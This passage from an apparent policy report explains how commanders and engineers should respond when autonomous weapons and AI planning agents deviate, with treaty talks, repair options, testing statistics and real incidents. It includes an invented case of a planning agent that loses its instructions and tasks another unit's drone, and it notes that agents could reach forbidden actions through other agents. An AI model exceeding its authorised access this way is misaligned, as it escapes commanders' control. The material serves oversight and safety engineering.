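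Suppose the strike on the lorry happens on a Monday. The commander probably could not have foreseen that the classifier would mistake a lorry for a radar. On Wednesday the reviewers warn every unit about the error and say they do not know its cause. On Friday another commander launches the same type of drone under the same limits, and it hits a second lorry. He cannot call the error unforeseeable, and he will have to explain why he took no extra precaution.

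The reviewers should record when they sent the warning and who opened it. A message on a server proves that headquarters knew about the fault, but not that the second commander did. Under Kwik's analysis, a commander who did not know about a risk has no criminal intent, even if the risk was technically knowable. Lawyers could still ask whether a reasonable commander would have read his warnings before launching.

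This gives commanders a reason not to check their strikes, since a unit that never does so will never acquire the knowledge that might count against it. Kwik assumes that commanders act in good faith, so his framework does not cover those who prefer not to know. He does note that commanders are legally expected to take active steps to reduce uncertainty, and that many scholars consider it unlawful to deploy a system without trying to understand it. But it is hard to prove that a commander avoided learning something. Having outsiders choose some of the missions for review helps, as long as they send the findings to the unit's commander even if the commander does not want them.

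The wording of the warning also matters. If the reviewers wrote on Wednesday, before anyone had tested the idea, that the classifier had trouble with "lorries carrying cranes", the second commander could reasonably go on attacking other vehicles. If the guess turned out to be wrong, the reviewers would have made the same mistake as commander D, but it would affect the whole army.

### The UN talks

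A treaty could require states to review autonomous weapons after use, but governments have not yet agreed to negotiate one. They have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible agreement but not on whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners urged states to use those elements as the basis for a year of treaty negotiations.

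The conference ended on 21 November with states agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but not committing to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

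The expert group's 2019 guiding principles list the same stages for legal review as Article 36, ending with adoption. They also call for risk assessment and mitigation throughout a weapon's design, development, testing and deployment. A government could cite that as a reason to reassess a weapon already in service, but the principles are not binding. Until states agree on something stronger, a country that wants a newly discovered fault to reopen its legal review will have to write that into its own rules, as Belgium appears to have done.

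## Turning findings into changed constraints

Once engineers have found the cause of a deviation, the commander can replace her temporary restrictions with a narrower, lasting change, usually in one of several places. For instance, to keep the planning agent away from a neighbouring unit's drone, engineers could add a sentence to the agent's instructions or limit what its login can access, or the commander could give tasking back to a person.

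### Where to make the repair

The times in this table are rough, and states divide the approvals differently.

| Place | How soon | How strong | Side effects | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission order | Minutes | Weak unless software enforces it | One more rule for crews to remember | Commander |
| Operating limit | Hours | Strong, if the machine measures correctly | Less area, time or speed | Commander, within the preset range |
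| Runtime check | Days to weeks | Strong for anything it can test | Blocks some useful actions | Programme engineers and commander |
| Tool permission | Minutes | Strong, if the agent has no other route | Legitimate requests fail too | Owner of the tool |
| Operator display | Weeks | Moderate | Slower decisions | Programme office |
| Model retraining | Weeks to months | Uncertain | Behaviour may change elsewhere | Programme office, perhaps weapons reviewers |
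| Removing the function | Minutes, if it has its own switch | Strongest | The unit loses the capability | Commander, or headquarters for a fleet |

Adding a line to the mission order is quick and lets the commander explain what she wants. But the order mainly affects people, because it doesn't change what a drone does until someone loads it into the drone's software. An operating limit suits anything the machine already measures, such as height or speed. If the limit depends on circumstances, such as whether a second sensor gives the same reading, somebody has to write a runtime check.

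Retraining is often a poor first response to a classifier's mistake. The same weights produce every label, so teaching a model about cranes may make it worse at recognising something else, and nobody can find out by reading the weights. If the new version differs substantially from the one officials approved, the US directive on autonomy in weapons also requires another senior review.

The commander can change the order tonight and have engineers build a check next month, as long as somebody remembers to reverse the change to the order if the check makes it unnecessary.

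### Why an instruction is weaker than a check outside the model

A language model reads its instructions as text, along with everything else in its context. A summary of that context may omit an instruction, or a retrieved document may contradict it. Even when the instruction is present, it only makes the model less likely to take the forbidden action. A check outside the model runs the same code on every proposed action, whatever the model has read.

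Small failure rates add up over a long task. Suppose an agent ignores an instruction in 1 per cent of the decisions where it matters. Over 200 such decisions, the agent has an 87 per cent chance of ignoring the instruction at least once (1 − 0.99^200). If an outside check stops 99 of every 100 forbidden actions, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 2 per cent.

Ying and colleagues define an agent's unsafe actions as those it can take but has no authority to take. Adding an instruction removes none of these actions and relies on the model not to take them. Restricting the agent's tools can remove them all. In their main experiment, agents with no forbidden action available never broke a limit.

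Companies now sell products that enforce constraints from outside the agent. NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform in September 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, it confines each agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave.

A check can still fail if its inputs are false or if it covers only one route. For example, if the planning agent cannot task the neighbour's drone itself, it might ask another agent with broader access to do it. The instruction is therefore still worth keeping, because it can tell the agent what to do instead.

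### Moving the boundary check

In event (a), the invented drone overshot its box by 140 m because the boundary check triggered only when the drone reached the edge. Moving the check 140 m inward would have prevented that excursion, but would not stop a faster drone in time. The braking formula used to explain the excursion gives an overshoot of about 229 m for a drone that reaches the edge at its top speed of 40 metres a second.

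The engineers therefore cap the speed at 20 metres a second within 500 m of any edge. They then add up the distance the drone needs at that speed:

- **Delay, 50 m.** The new check waits for several position readings to agree, so that one false reading cannot turn the drone round. This and the autopilot's reaction take 2.5 seconds, and 20 × 2.5 = 50.
- **Turn, 70 m.** The drone turns in a circle with a radius of 70 m. If it is heading straight for the edge, it gets 70 m closer before it is flying parallel to it.
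- **Navigation error, 20 m.** This allows for patrols with a poor satellite signal.

The total is 140 m, the same as the observed excursion, although the drone was flying faster that day. A margin of about 20 per cent brings it to 168 m, so the engineers set the turn to begin 170 m inside the line. The inner line then encloses:

(4.00 − 0.34) × (3.00 − 0.34) = 3.66 × 2.66 = 9.7 km²

The box covers 12 km², so the drone has lost 19 per cent of the area where it can fly freely. It may lose less of its view, because its camera can see into the outer strip from inside the line. It will also fly more slowly near the edges and search less ground in its 90 minutes.

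The commander might want the margin only along the eastern edge, which protects an air corridor. That strip is 3 km long, so she would lose 0.51 km², or about 4 per cent. But the drone would keep crossing the other three edges, and each crossing would still be a deviation. She would first have to move those edges outward in the order, with the agreement of whoever controls the airspace beyond them.

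### Repairing the other three events

The late return, event (b), happened because a stray packet restarted the timer. Engineers change the timer so that it restarts only when a complete, current and signed message arrives from the operator's station. They also shorten it from 20 to 18 seconds, so the return begins 23 seconds after the link fails, two seconds before the deadline. The drone will now return more often when the link is poor, so the commander should approve the change and write the new definition of "a link" into her order.

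She could also plan routes on which the link is less likely to fail. *Risks and Control Measures for Assuring the Safety of Trustworthy Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) reviews published protective measures. One is a path planner that avoids areas where satellite navigation is jammed, which makes the journey longer and slower. Another, ContainerDrone, detects attacks that flood a drone with traffic and switches the drone to a secure mode. The survey does not test these designs against one another.

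Preventing another strike like the one on the lorry, event (c), takes more than one change. The unit adopts the display with a close-up and a second-best label, but 30 per cent of the operators who saw it in the invented trial still confirmed the lorry. The engineers therefore add a runtime check that keeps the weapon locked unless a separate receiver has picked up radar transmissions from the vehicle. Suppose the receiver wrongly attributes transmissions to 1 lorry in 20, and its errors are independent of the operator's. About 1.5 per cent of lorries that look like radars would then be cleared for attack (0.30 × 0.05), compared with 85 per cent with the old display and no receiver.

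The receiver cannot detect a radar that is switched off, so the drone will miss some lawful targets, and the commander has to decide whether to accept that. Engineers can meanwhile retrain the classifier on pictures of lorries with cranes and other lattice-like loads. The commander should keep the separate check after the retraining, because the next mistake may involve an object that was not in those pictures.

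For the planning agent's tasking, event (d), the administrator first replaces the agent's login with one that covers only its own unit. This works even if the agent has lost its instructions. Engineers then change the software around the model so that it copies the limits word for word into the context after every summary. The agent also gets a way to ask the neighbouring unit's watch officer for a drone, since the images it obtained were useful and somebody may want similar ones again.

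### A robot that restricts itself

People decide on every change in these repairs. In *An ethical adaptor*, Arkin and Ulam (2009) proposed that a robot could restrict its own weapons during a mission, using a number they called guilt. The work was part of a three-year project that Arkin (2009) reported to the US Army Research Office in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) describe the design in detail and stress that the robot does not feel anything.

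Before firing, the robot's ethical governor checks the attack against stored rules and estimates the damage it would do to civilians and their property. After firing, the robot estimates the actual damage from its sensors and any reports from people on the ground. If the actual damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set threshold, the robot calculates an amount of guilt:

guilt from one attack = a × (weighted damage − the robot's guilt threshold)

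The weighted damage is the sum of four counts, each multiplied by its own weight, plus anything the operator adds as criticism. The factor *a* depends on the mission's military necessity. In the demonstration it was 1 for low necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.

The robot adds each new amount to its running total, which can only rise during the mission unless an operator intervenes. Every class of weapon has its own limit, lowest for the most destructive. When the total passes a limit, the robot loses that class for the rest of the mission. The last step is:

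IF total guilt > maximum THEN no lethal action is permitted

The robot can then only scout or watch until people hold an after-action review. An operator can override the lock but must explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an outside review.

Arkin and colleagues demonstrated this in simulation with an unmanned helicopter carrying guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. The maximum was 100. The helicopter dropped a bomb, expecting no civilian harm, but killed two civilians and badly damaged a building. The calculation was:

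| Component | Count | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | 0 | Infinite | Treated as 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target justified | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what the target justified | 1 | 25 | 25 |

The products add up to 77, and 0.75 × 77 = 57.75. That passed the limit for bombs, so the helicopter attacked its next target with missiles. More civilians died, the total reached the maximum, and the helicopter lost all its weapons.

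Arkin and colleagues call the numbers arbitrary placeholders and the system a proof of concept. The weights still show a problem with the idea, because a robot that expected many deaths and judged them acceptable would accumulate very little guilt. The two deaths contributed only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and nearly all the rest came from damage beyond what the target was supposed to justify.

The adaptor also depends on the robot finding out what it hit. The drone on the invented patrol recorded a destroyed radar, so its guilt would have stayed at zero until somebody reported the lorry. Taking away its larger weapons would not have made it any less likely to misidentify the next lorry. The adaptor is better understood as a way to limit further harm while nobody knows the cause.

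The after-action review was also supposed to turn the causes of the guilt into new prohibitions for later missions. Arkin and colleagues included this step in the design but had not built it. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the US Defense Department intended to use Arkin's system. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes his later work with Lockheed Martin engineers on scoring a weapon in simulated missions before anyone fields it.

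### A constraint language for agents

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a more practical way to add a rule to an agent. AgentSpec is a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. A rule for the planning agent might look like this:

```
rule @own_sensors_only
trigger task_sensor
check !belongs_to_own_unit
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The software that runs the agent pauses before the agent acts, after it receives a result, and when it finishes. This rule's trigger fires when the agent is about to task a sensor. The software then tests the condition, where "!" means "not". If the sensor belongs to another unit, the software prompts a person to decide whether to go ahead. If a rule has several conditions, the software enforces it only when all of them are true.

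Besides asking a person, a rule can stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or tell the model to reconsider. Telling the model to reconsider is much weaker, because the model whose action set off the rule still makes the decision.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. The rules stopped over 90 per cent of the unsafe programs that a coding agent tried to run, and every hazardous household task given to a simulated robot. With the rules in place, driving software complied with traffic rules in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken them or got stuck. Testing the rules' conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, whereas the coding agent took about 25 seconds to finish a task and the household agent about 10.

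The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks the household robot completed, from 58.62 per cent to 54.26 per cent. In the coding tests, the rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers inspected these and judged 58 of them, about 17 per cent, to be harmless. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing, so a unit should expect worse results against a fault nobody has described.

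They also asked OpenAI's o1 model to write the rules. Its rules caught 87 per cent of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some rules were too narrow. One meant to protect configuration files covered only the files named in the examples, and a speed limit applied only in the fast lane. Others were too broad, such as a rule against dangerous pouring that stopped the robot from watering a plant. A language model can save an engineer time on a first draft, but somebody has to check the draft for both kinds of error.

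Work from 2026 extends this approach. AgentLTL adds rules about the order of steps in a run, and the Autonomy Under Law Architecture ties each rule to a paragraph of the mission order.

Some requirements, such as that an agent's summaries be complete, do not fit a yes-or-no rule. Engineers can put these in a probabilistic behavioural contract, which sets how often the agent must comply and how quickly it must recover from a lapse. The contract might require the agent to include every limit in at least 95 per cent of its summaries and to restore a missing limit within two steps. Such a contract would be a bad way to control weapons, because one that required an operator's confirmation in 99.9 per cent of attacks would allow one unconfirmed attack in every 1,000.

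### How repairs go wrong

Engineers who state the cause of an incident in general terms before writing a rule can avoid the most common temptation, which is to fit the rule to that incident alone. In the invented example, the classifier assigned high confidence to an object unlike any in its tests, and the operator had no other source of information. A ban on attacking lorries with cranes would have saved the lorry in the example, but not one carrying scaffolding. A repair aimed at the cause should protect both lorries.

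Two sensible repairs can also conflict. If the drone's base lies south of the box, the repaired timer sends it home when the link fails, but the repaired boundary check turns it back 170 m before the southern edge. Engineers would miss this conflict if they only tested each repair separately.

Arkin and colleagues' governor handles conflicts by testing prohibitions first. If an attack would break any of them, the robot does not fire, even if the rules of engagement would otherwise require it to. This works for weapons because a robot can nearly always hold its fire. But a drone in the air has to fly somewhere, so the commander needs an exception, such as an agreed gap in the southern edge for a returning drone. AgentSpec's published grammar has no field for ranking rules, so engineers would have to write the exception into the rules' conditions.

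Limits also accumulate. If each of ten rules wrongly blocks 3 per cent of useful actions, independently of the others, together they block 26 per cent (1 − 0.97^10). Operators under pressure will then look for ways round them. They may approve every prompt without reading it, or borrow an administrator's login. These workarounds disable much of the system's protection, even though it has more rules than ever. Tracking overrides and approval times would reveal the problem early. For example, an operator who approves 200 prompts in a row, each within a second, is not reading them.

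The last mistake is to change the machine without changing the written authorisation. If a technician sets the inner line at 170 m and tells nobody, the next planner will assume that the drone can still search the whole 12 km². An enemy radar near the edge might go unnoticed because each unit thinks another drone is covering the strip. Loosening a limit is more dangerous, because a technician who widens a login's permissions gives the agent access that no commander has authorised. Blycha and colleagues argue that the enforcement an organisation writes for its own agents can determine which resources they reach, but not the authority under which they act. Someone with that authority also has to approve the change in the order.

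### The change record

A change record keeps the order and the machine in agreement. It needs an entry for each repair, with the finding, the old limit, the new limit, the person who approved it and the conditions under which it expires. For the invented patrol it might read:

| Finding | Old limit | New limit | Approver | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Boundary check fired too late | Turn at the line, at any speed | Turn 170 m inside, at no more than 20 m/s within 500 m of an edge | Commander | New box, drone type or payload |
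| (b) Stray packet restarted the timer | Any packet counts as a link; 20-second timer | Only complete, current, signed messages count; 18-second timer | Commander | Next change to the radio or its software |
| (c) Lorry with a crane labelled a radar | Score of 0.90 and operator's confirmation | Also a detected radar transmission; display shows a close-up and second label | Commander, on legal advice | New classifier or receiver |
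| (d) Limit lost and login too broad | Login reaches other units' sensors | Login reaches own unit's only; limits copied after each summary | Commander | 90 days, or a change in the unit's sensors |

Each entry should name a person, not just "the commander", because someone else will hold that post next year. It should also state the limit's purpose. Otherwise, a later officer may delete the 170 m margin because it looks odd, or keep it for years after the air corridor has moved.

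Arkin and colleagues' format for their governor's rules has other fields worth copying. Each rule records its legal or operational origin, whether it is active, and a full description in words beside the logical form that the software tests. For example, one rule pairs a ban on attacking cultural property with a condition about whether the target is close to a cultural landmark. A lawyer and an engineer can compare the two and notice that "close" needs to be defined as a distance.

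When a restriction reaches its expiry date, it should stay in force until a named person decides whether to renew, change or remove it. If it simply lapsed, the drone's authority would widen without anyone deciding that it should. A temporary permission, by contrast, should end on its expiry date. The person named for each restriction can also remove it once it is outdated, before operators start working around it.

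Finally, the record should list which machines have received the change. If headquarters approves the new timer for 200 drones and technicians have updated 140, the other 60 can still miss their deadline. Commanders need to keep the temporary restriction on those 60 until technicians update them.

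## Testing the change and deciding when to widen the envelope

Engineers test a repair in five stages, starting with the cheapest and safest. They replay the mission that went wrong, replay stored missions that went well, and simulate situations that have not come up before. Then the unit flies the repaired system under restrictions, and the commander returns it to general use. If the repair fails at any stage, engineers change it and go back to the first replay, because the change may have broken something that worked before.

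### The order of tests

Engineers first test the repair by replaying the case that prompted it. For the late return on the invented patrol, they feed the repaired timer the same stray packet four seconds after the link fails, and the drone should begin its return at 23 seconds. They install all the repairs together to see whether the new timer and the new boundary check conflict.

Replaying missions that went well is a regression test, which shows whether a change has broken something that used to work. The unit should keep a library of recorded missions for this, including every mission with a deviation it has already repaired, so that engineers can catch a new repair that brings back an old fault. Engineers should set some of the missions aside for the final check, because a repair adjusted until it passes every mission in the library may still fail on others.

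Because an agent's results vary between runs, engineers must run each stored mission many times and compare success rates. Suppose the invented planning agent produces a usable plan in 92 of 100 replays before a repair and in 85 of 100 after it. The repair may have made the agent worse, but a gap that size could easily be chance. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in which the reported effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

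Engineers can use simulation to vary conditions that were fixed in the recorded missions. They might load the lorry with scaffolding instead of a crane, or send stray packets every few seconds. But a simulator contains only what somebody put into it, so the next stage has to be a real flight. The drone first flies with its weapon locked and records which objects it would have attacked. Staff can then check those objects without anyone having been hurt.

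### What the receiver check costs

After event (c), the strike on the lorry, engineers added a check that keeps the weapon locked unless a separate receiver has picked up radar transmissions from the target. Suppose the drones had already carried this receiver for months and logged its readings, although the targeting software ignored them. The stored missions include 60 attacks on objects that staff later confirmed were radars. When engineers replay the missions with the check switched on, it blocks the strike on the lorry, but it also blocks 9 of the 60 valid attacks (15 per cent) because those radars were not transmitting at the time.

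The blocked strike on the lorry is weak evidence that the check works, because engineers designed the check after studying that strike. A fault that locked the weapon permanently would have passed the same test, and a check that stopped only 5 per cent of wrong attacks could have passed it by chance. To find out how well the check works, engineers need to try it on many lorries, including some parked near working radars. If the receiver wrongly cleared 5 lorries out of 100, its true error rate would probably be between 2 and 11 per cent.

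The 15 per cent is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8 to 26 per cent. Engineers should look at which nine attacks the check blocked. If all nine were on one type of radar that transmits only in short bursts, the drone has become nearly useless against that type, which the average doesn't show.

The commander has to decide whether preventing wrong attacks justifies missing some radars. Suppose that without a check, the drones would attack two lorries for every 60 radars. A check that stops 95 per cent of the wrong attacks would prevent 1.9 of them, but it would also leave nine radars unattacked, or nearly five for each lorry spared. An engineer can calculate that ratio, and the legal adviser can say which precautions the law requires, but no one at the meeting represents the lorry drivers. The commander should also consult the headquarters that sends the aircrews,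 because they will have to fly past the radars that survive.

She may be able to reduce the number of valid attacks lost. If an analyst could identify six of the nine silent radars from a separate source and unlock the weapon for them, the drones would lose three valid attacks in 60, or 5 per cent. But the analyst might approve an attack on a lorry by mistake, so engineers would have to test this procedure as well.

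### What a clean record shows

Suppose the repaired drone flies 60 missions without a deviation. If the missions were comparable and independent, and each had the same probability p of a deviation, the probability of a clean record over n missions would be:

(1 − p)^n

The 95 per cent upper bound on the deviation rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives approximately:

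p = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Sixty missions without a deviation support the claim that the deviation rate is below about 5 per cent, and 300 support a bound of about 1 per cent. A single deviation raises the bound considerably.

| Record | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 deviations in 60 missions | 0% | About 5% |
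| 1 deviation in 60 missions | 1.7% | About 7.7% |
| 0 deviations in 300 missions | 0% | About 1% |
| 1 deviation in 300 missions | 0.3% | About 1.6% |

After one deviation in 60, the unit would need another 33 clean missions to get the bound back to 5 per cent. A 5 per cent rate would still mean 24 deviations a month in a fleet flying 480 missions. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean missions, so commanders also need evidence about rare and serious errors from analysing the code and testing the checks around it.

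The system may also have faced the relevant test on only some of the missions. If the drone lost its link on only 6 of the 60 missions, the unit has tested the repaired timer six times, and the drone could still be late on up to 39 per cent of the occasions when it loses its link. The 3/n shortcut gives 50 per cent here because it is accurate only for larger numbers of trials. Similarly, sixty missions over an empty road would not test whether the drone would attack a lorry.

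Missions can also be too alike to count separately. Suppose the unit flew its 60 missions in 12 groups of five, each on one day over one road. If the missions in a group always turned out the same way, the unit would have only 12 independent trials, and the bound would rise to 22 per cent. Missed deviations raise the bound too. If reviewers overlook three in ten, the bound for a clean record of 60 independent missions is about 7 per cent.

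### When the evidence expires

The calculation applies to future missions only if they resemble the past ones. Strictly, the count should go back to zero after a software update. Engineers can keep the old record for any function that they can show the update could not have affected. For example, a change to the return timer need not invalidate the evidence about the camera. That argument is harder to make after retraining the classifier.

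A clean record is very weak evidence of how the drone will perform after it moves to a new region or the enemy adapts. A new region may contain objects the classifier has never seen, or many more lorries for each radar. An adapting enemy is harder to allow for, because the enemy chooses what the drone will meet. If the enemy learned that the drone does not attack silent radars, its crews would switch them off more often, and the check might then block most valid attacks instead of 15 per cent. The enemy could also put a cheap transmitter on a civilian lorry to draw attacks away from the real radars.

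The commander can deal with this by giving the evidence an expiry date. She might accept the evidence from the 60 missions for 90 days, or until engineers install a new classifier, the drone moves to another region, or intelligence staff report a change in how the enemy uses its radars, whichever comes first. When the evidence expires, the drone should go back to flying under restrictions until the unit has gathered more.

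Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing other methods from civilian regulators. A military could write screening rules that determine which evidence remains valid after a declared update. It could also adopt the kind of change control plan that US regulators use for medical devices, which authorises a limited range of modifications in advance. For instance, the commander could approve any return timer setting between 15 and 18 seconds once engineers had tested the whole range.

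These methods do not help when an agent's memory changes its behaviour and nobody declares an update. To detect such changes, engineers could keep a frozen copy of the agent that passed the tests, regularly give it a sample of the inputs from live missions, and compare its choices with those of the agent in service. A large enough difference would reopen the approval. Richard and colleagues note that many such methods exist only in preprints and that nobody has validated them in military command and control.

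### Changing software between flights: the X-62A

The US Air Force has constantly changed AI software while flying it on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 fighter based at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), with the Air Force's test pilot school. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how developers loaded their AI agents into the aircraft in early December 2022 and flew it several times over several days.

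The agents had already beaten human pilots in simulated dogfights, but no rules in those simulations stopped the agents from exceeding the F-16's structural limits. Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024) reports that the programme added these rules shortly before the live flights. A simulated victory may therefore have included turns that would have broken a real aircraft.

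In stages, the team widened what the agents could do. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres, then offensive ones, and finally flying nose to nose. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the team trained and tested the agents for compliance with safety rules on aircraft limits, avoiding collisions with the ground or other aircraft, combat training, the zones in which weapons may be used, and clear lines of fire. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the AI followed all the training rules.

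Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that changes to flight-critical software totaled more than 100,000 lines across 21 test flights, an average of almost 4,800 lines a flight. Unlike Kohler, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 flights before the dogfights. It reports that the pilots aboard never had to take control away from the AI on those flights, and Kohler reports that they did not use the safety switch during the dogfights either.

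Even if the software had stayed the same, 21 flights without a takeover would show only that the takeover rate was likely below about 13 per cent. Because the software changed so much, the flights do not amount to a record for any one version. The team could accept this because safety did not depend on the agents' record. The pilots could switch the AI off independently, and the aircraft had a separate safety trip system. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, that system let the team update the agents and fly them again within hours without airworthiness problems. A drone with no pilot aboard would need a comparably independent check before its operators could safely change its software so quickly.

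The tests continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*. The 310th Space Wing's *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* describes a flight in which Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall sat in the front seat while agents responded to a simulated threat. The Air Force has since been upgrading the aircraft so researchers can test AI with several types of operational sensor, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*.

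### Tightening quickly and widening slowly

If the commander tightens a limit unnecessarily, the unit loses some useful flights and she can reverse the order the next day, but if she widens it too soon, somebody may die. A fault is also easier to detect than to rule out. One wrong strike is enough to reveal it, while after 60 clean missions the failure rate could still be as high as 5 per cent. So there is a good case for restricting a system on limited evidence and requiring much more before removing the restriction.

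For the invented drone, the commander could widen the envelope in three steps.

| Step | What the drone may do | What it must show before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search with its weapon locked and record what it would have attacked | 60 comparable missions with no wrong target |
| 2 | Attack in daylight, when both the operator and an analyst confirm the target | 60 more missions with no deviation |
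| 3 | Attack under the original order, with the repairs in place | A fresh review after 90 days |

If the drone deviates, it returns to the previous step. The commander may not go beyond the original order if that would exceed her authority or the conditions of the legal review.

She should fix the number of missions before the first flight and keep every result. A drone that deviates on 6 per cent of missions has only about a 2 per cent chance of flying 60 in a row without deviating. But if staff restart the count after each deviation and ignore the earlier missions, the drone will pass eventually.

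A commander who widens the envelope slowly runs the same risk as one who suspends the drone, because her unit may use artillery instead. Suppose the receiver check blocks nine valid attacks in every 60 and the unit shells all nine radars. If one in five of those bombardments hit civilians, there would be 1.8 harmful attacks, almost as many as the 1.9 the check prevented. The unit would have spent extra time and ammunition for almost no reduction in harm. A very narrow envelope may also send soldiers into danger to do the drone's job, and a weapon that stays locked cannot build a record of armed missions.

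This is a strong argument against leaving restrictions in place indefinitely, but a weaker one against imposing them quickly. The commander does not have to shell the nine radars, and she can measure what her unit does when the drone is unavailable. If the unit uses less discriminate weapons instead, she should include the harm they cause when deciding how fast to move to the next step.

The pace should also depend on the kind of repair. A return timer is a few lines of ordinary code, which engineers can test in an afternoon against nearly every pattern of packets. Waiting for 300 flights before trusting it would make little sense. A retrained classifier needs longer, because nobody can list all the objects it might mistake for a radar.

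### Normalisation of deviance

A commander can also widen an envelope without deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) for the way small breaches come to seem acceptable. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas leaked past rubber seals in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, starting with the second shuttle flight in 1981, although the design did not allow for any damage. But each shuttle had come back safely, so engineers and managers judged the risk acceptable and kept flying. Vaughan argued that they were mostly following their organisation's rules, and that each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before.

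The same thing could happen if the hypothetical drone kept leaving its box by 20 m. After the first few times, staff might stop reporting it, and a technician might set the alarm to sound only at 50 m because everyone found the alarm annoying. The next officer would learn that 50 m was the limit.

Monitoring software can make this mistake too. Some monitors compare an agent's behaviour with its own rolling average. Suppose the share of the planning agent's requests that involve other units' sensors rises by one percentage point a month, and the alarm sounds only if the share is five points above the previous month's figure. After a year the share has risen by 12 points without triggering the alarm. Richard and colleagues recommend pairing such monitors with a fixed reference that testers have validated.

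For the same reason, reviewers should compare each mission with the written limit, not with last month's flights. If the drone regularly exceeds a limit, engineers should prevent it from doing so, or the commander should change the limit openly and record why. Discipline is unlikely to solve the problem, because the people involved usually think they are doing their jobs properly. Someone from another unit, who has not grown used to the breaches, is more likely to notice them.

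### The US Navy's drone-boat accidents

In the summer of 2025 the US Navy had two accidents while testing autonomous boats off California. On 23 June a support boat was towing an unmanned boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the unmanned boat's engine started. The unmanned boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out and he declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the unmanned boat had received "an inadvertent command", but did not say whether a person or a machine had sent it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The Navy halted activity for a safety stand-down and said it was adding safety procedures.

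Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives a fuller account, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The boat was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC, made by BlackSea Technologies and running autonomy software from L3Harris. Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on the boat's autonomous mode. In that mode, the software had to keep the boat 80 metres away from every other object, including the boat towing it. L3Harris said the operator was not its employee.

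Manson reports that engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently, and that rival companies were to start sharing safety lessons. With the button, the boat should pass a replay of the failed test, since the same stray message would no longer start it. But if somebody pressed the button too early, the software might again try to move the boat 80 metres away from another boat it was tied to. A simulation with the towline attached would show whether engineers had fixed that as well.

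The second accident came a few weeks later. A drone boat stalled during a test, and while officials were trying to fix the software, another drone boat hit it and flew over its deck. BlackSea had built one boat and its rival Saronic the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) described it as apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind. A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a mixture of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment.

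After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to Reuters. The Navy also reorganised its programmes in late 2025, bringing about 200 projects under one office. The Maritime Executive's *GAO* reports that the reorganisation followed an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which had completed the classified version in March, before either accident, so the reorganisation was not simply a response to the accidents.

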